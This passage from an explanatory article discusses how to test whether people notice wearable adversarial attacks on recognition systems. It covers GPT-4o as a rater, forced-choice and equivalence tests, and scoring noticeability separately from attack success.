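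Li and colleagues also trained a neural network on their ratings and eye-tracking data. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.75 on pictures of attacks it had seen in training, 0.55 on unseen attacks and 0.43 on the toy-car photographs. It did better than SSIM each time, but it was less accurate on new attacks in real photographs, which are what a benchmark mainly needs to assess.

### Models as raters

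GPT-4o did better than the automatic measures in the ImageNet study. It rated 96% of the real images positively and 89% to 95% of the images from four of the six attacks negatively. Its ranking of the six attacks was also similar to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.77 calculated from the table. Rating nearly 3,000 images cost about $5.

But GPT-4o was least reliable on the subtlest attacks. It gave a negative rating to 61% of the ACA images but only 29% of the AdvPP images. On average, it rated AdvPP images as real, while people rated them as modified and scored them 1.1 points lower than real images. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o alone would have concluded that AdvPP was hard to notice.

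These results come from a 2024 model and photographs of objects. Newer models may perform better, but they need testing against human ratings of worn attacks before they can replace people. A vision model could also have the same weakness as the system under attack, because a pattern designed to mislead one neural network may mislead another.

Models are more useful for screening designs before a human study. Li and colleagues added their trained network's score to the design goals of an existing car attack. In their best-documented setting, 11 people then rated the new pattern about 19% more natural. Human ratings were needed to confirm the gain because an attack designed to score well with a model may only exploit the model's mistakes.

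### A sound perception test

A test for worn attacks could use photographs from the benchmark. Each volunteer would appear with every attack and with harmless objects of the same shape, such as plain glasses and glasses with an ordinary printed pattern. Comparing attack glasses only with a bare face would partly measure whether viewers notice glasses. The researchers should fix the set of images in advance and include several angles and distances, so that nobody can pick the most flattering view.

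In a forced-choice test, viewers see two pictures and have to say which looks more unusual. The pictures should show different people, one with the attack and one with a harmless object, because a guard never sees the same person in both versions side by side. The attack should appear equally often on the left and right.

Forced choice removes much of the effect of personal caution. Suppose one viewer calls 31% of attack pictures and 7% of control pictures odd, while another calls 69% and 31% odd. Under the standard statistical model of such judgements, both can see the difference equally well, but the second is less cautious about calling a picture odd. Both would choose the attack in about 76% of pairs. Fazlija and colleagues prefer a five-point scale because it records how confident people are. A forced-choice test can record this too if it asks for a confidence rating after each choice.

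The viewers should not know which objects are attacks or which method the researchers developed. To measure what people notice without a warning, the researchers could first show a short video of several people arriving at a door and ask whether anyone should be stopped. Each viewer can answer only once before knowing what to look for, so this part needs more people. Eye tracking could record where viewers look without drawing their attention to the attack. In the car study, viewers looked more at the car when they found its pattern unnatural.

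Researchers should also report how many people they excluded and why, because an unusually attentive group may notice more than the public. In the first ImageNet experiment, only 74 of 128 invited people provided usable ratings, and 17 failed a colour-vision test although all had reported normal colour vision. Some of them may not have been paying attention.

The analysis has to allow for clustering by viewer and by picture, which Fazlija and colleagues did with a mixed-effects model. A face test would also need a term for the person wearing the attack, and it would need more than two wearers even if it had thousands of viewers.

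To claim that an attack goes unnoticed, researchers need an equivalence test, because finding no clear difference is not enough. Suppose viewers choose attack glasses over plain ones as the odd pair in 53% of trials, with a 90% interval of 46% to 60%. They may be guessing, or they may notice the attack fairly often. In an equivalence test, researchers set a margin beforehand, for example 45% to 55%, and the whole interval must lie inside it. Even if viewers chose the attack glasses exactly half the time, this would take about 270 independent judgements, and more when the same people and pictures appear repeatedly. In the ImageNet study, all six attacks failed a test of this kind.

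Every new group should also judge a few pairs from earlier studies. If its answers on those pairs differ greatly from those of earlier groups, its results for a new attack are not directly comparable with the old ones.

### Noticeability as a separate score

A benchmark should score attack success and noticeability separately because their relative importance depends on where the system is used. Suppose one impersonation attack fools the camera in 90% of attempts, but a guard stops 60% of its wearers. Another fools the camera in 50% of attempts, and the guard stops 10%. If the guard's decision does not depend on the camera's, 36% of wearers get through with the first attack (0.9 × 0.4) and 45% with the second (0.5 × 0.9). At an unattended door, the figures are 90% and 50%, so the first attack is the greater threat there.

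A benchmark should not calculate such a combined figure from its perception test, because choosing which of two photographs looks odder is a different task from deciding whether to stop someone. It can publish both scores for every attack and control object, and call one attack better overall only if it does better on one score and at least as well on the other.
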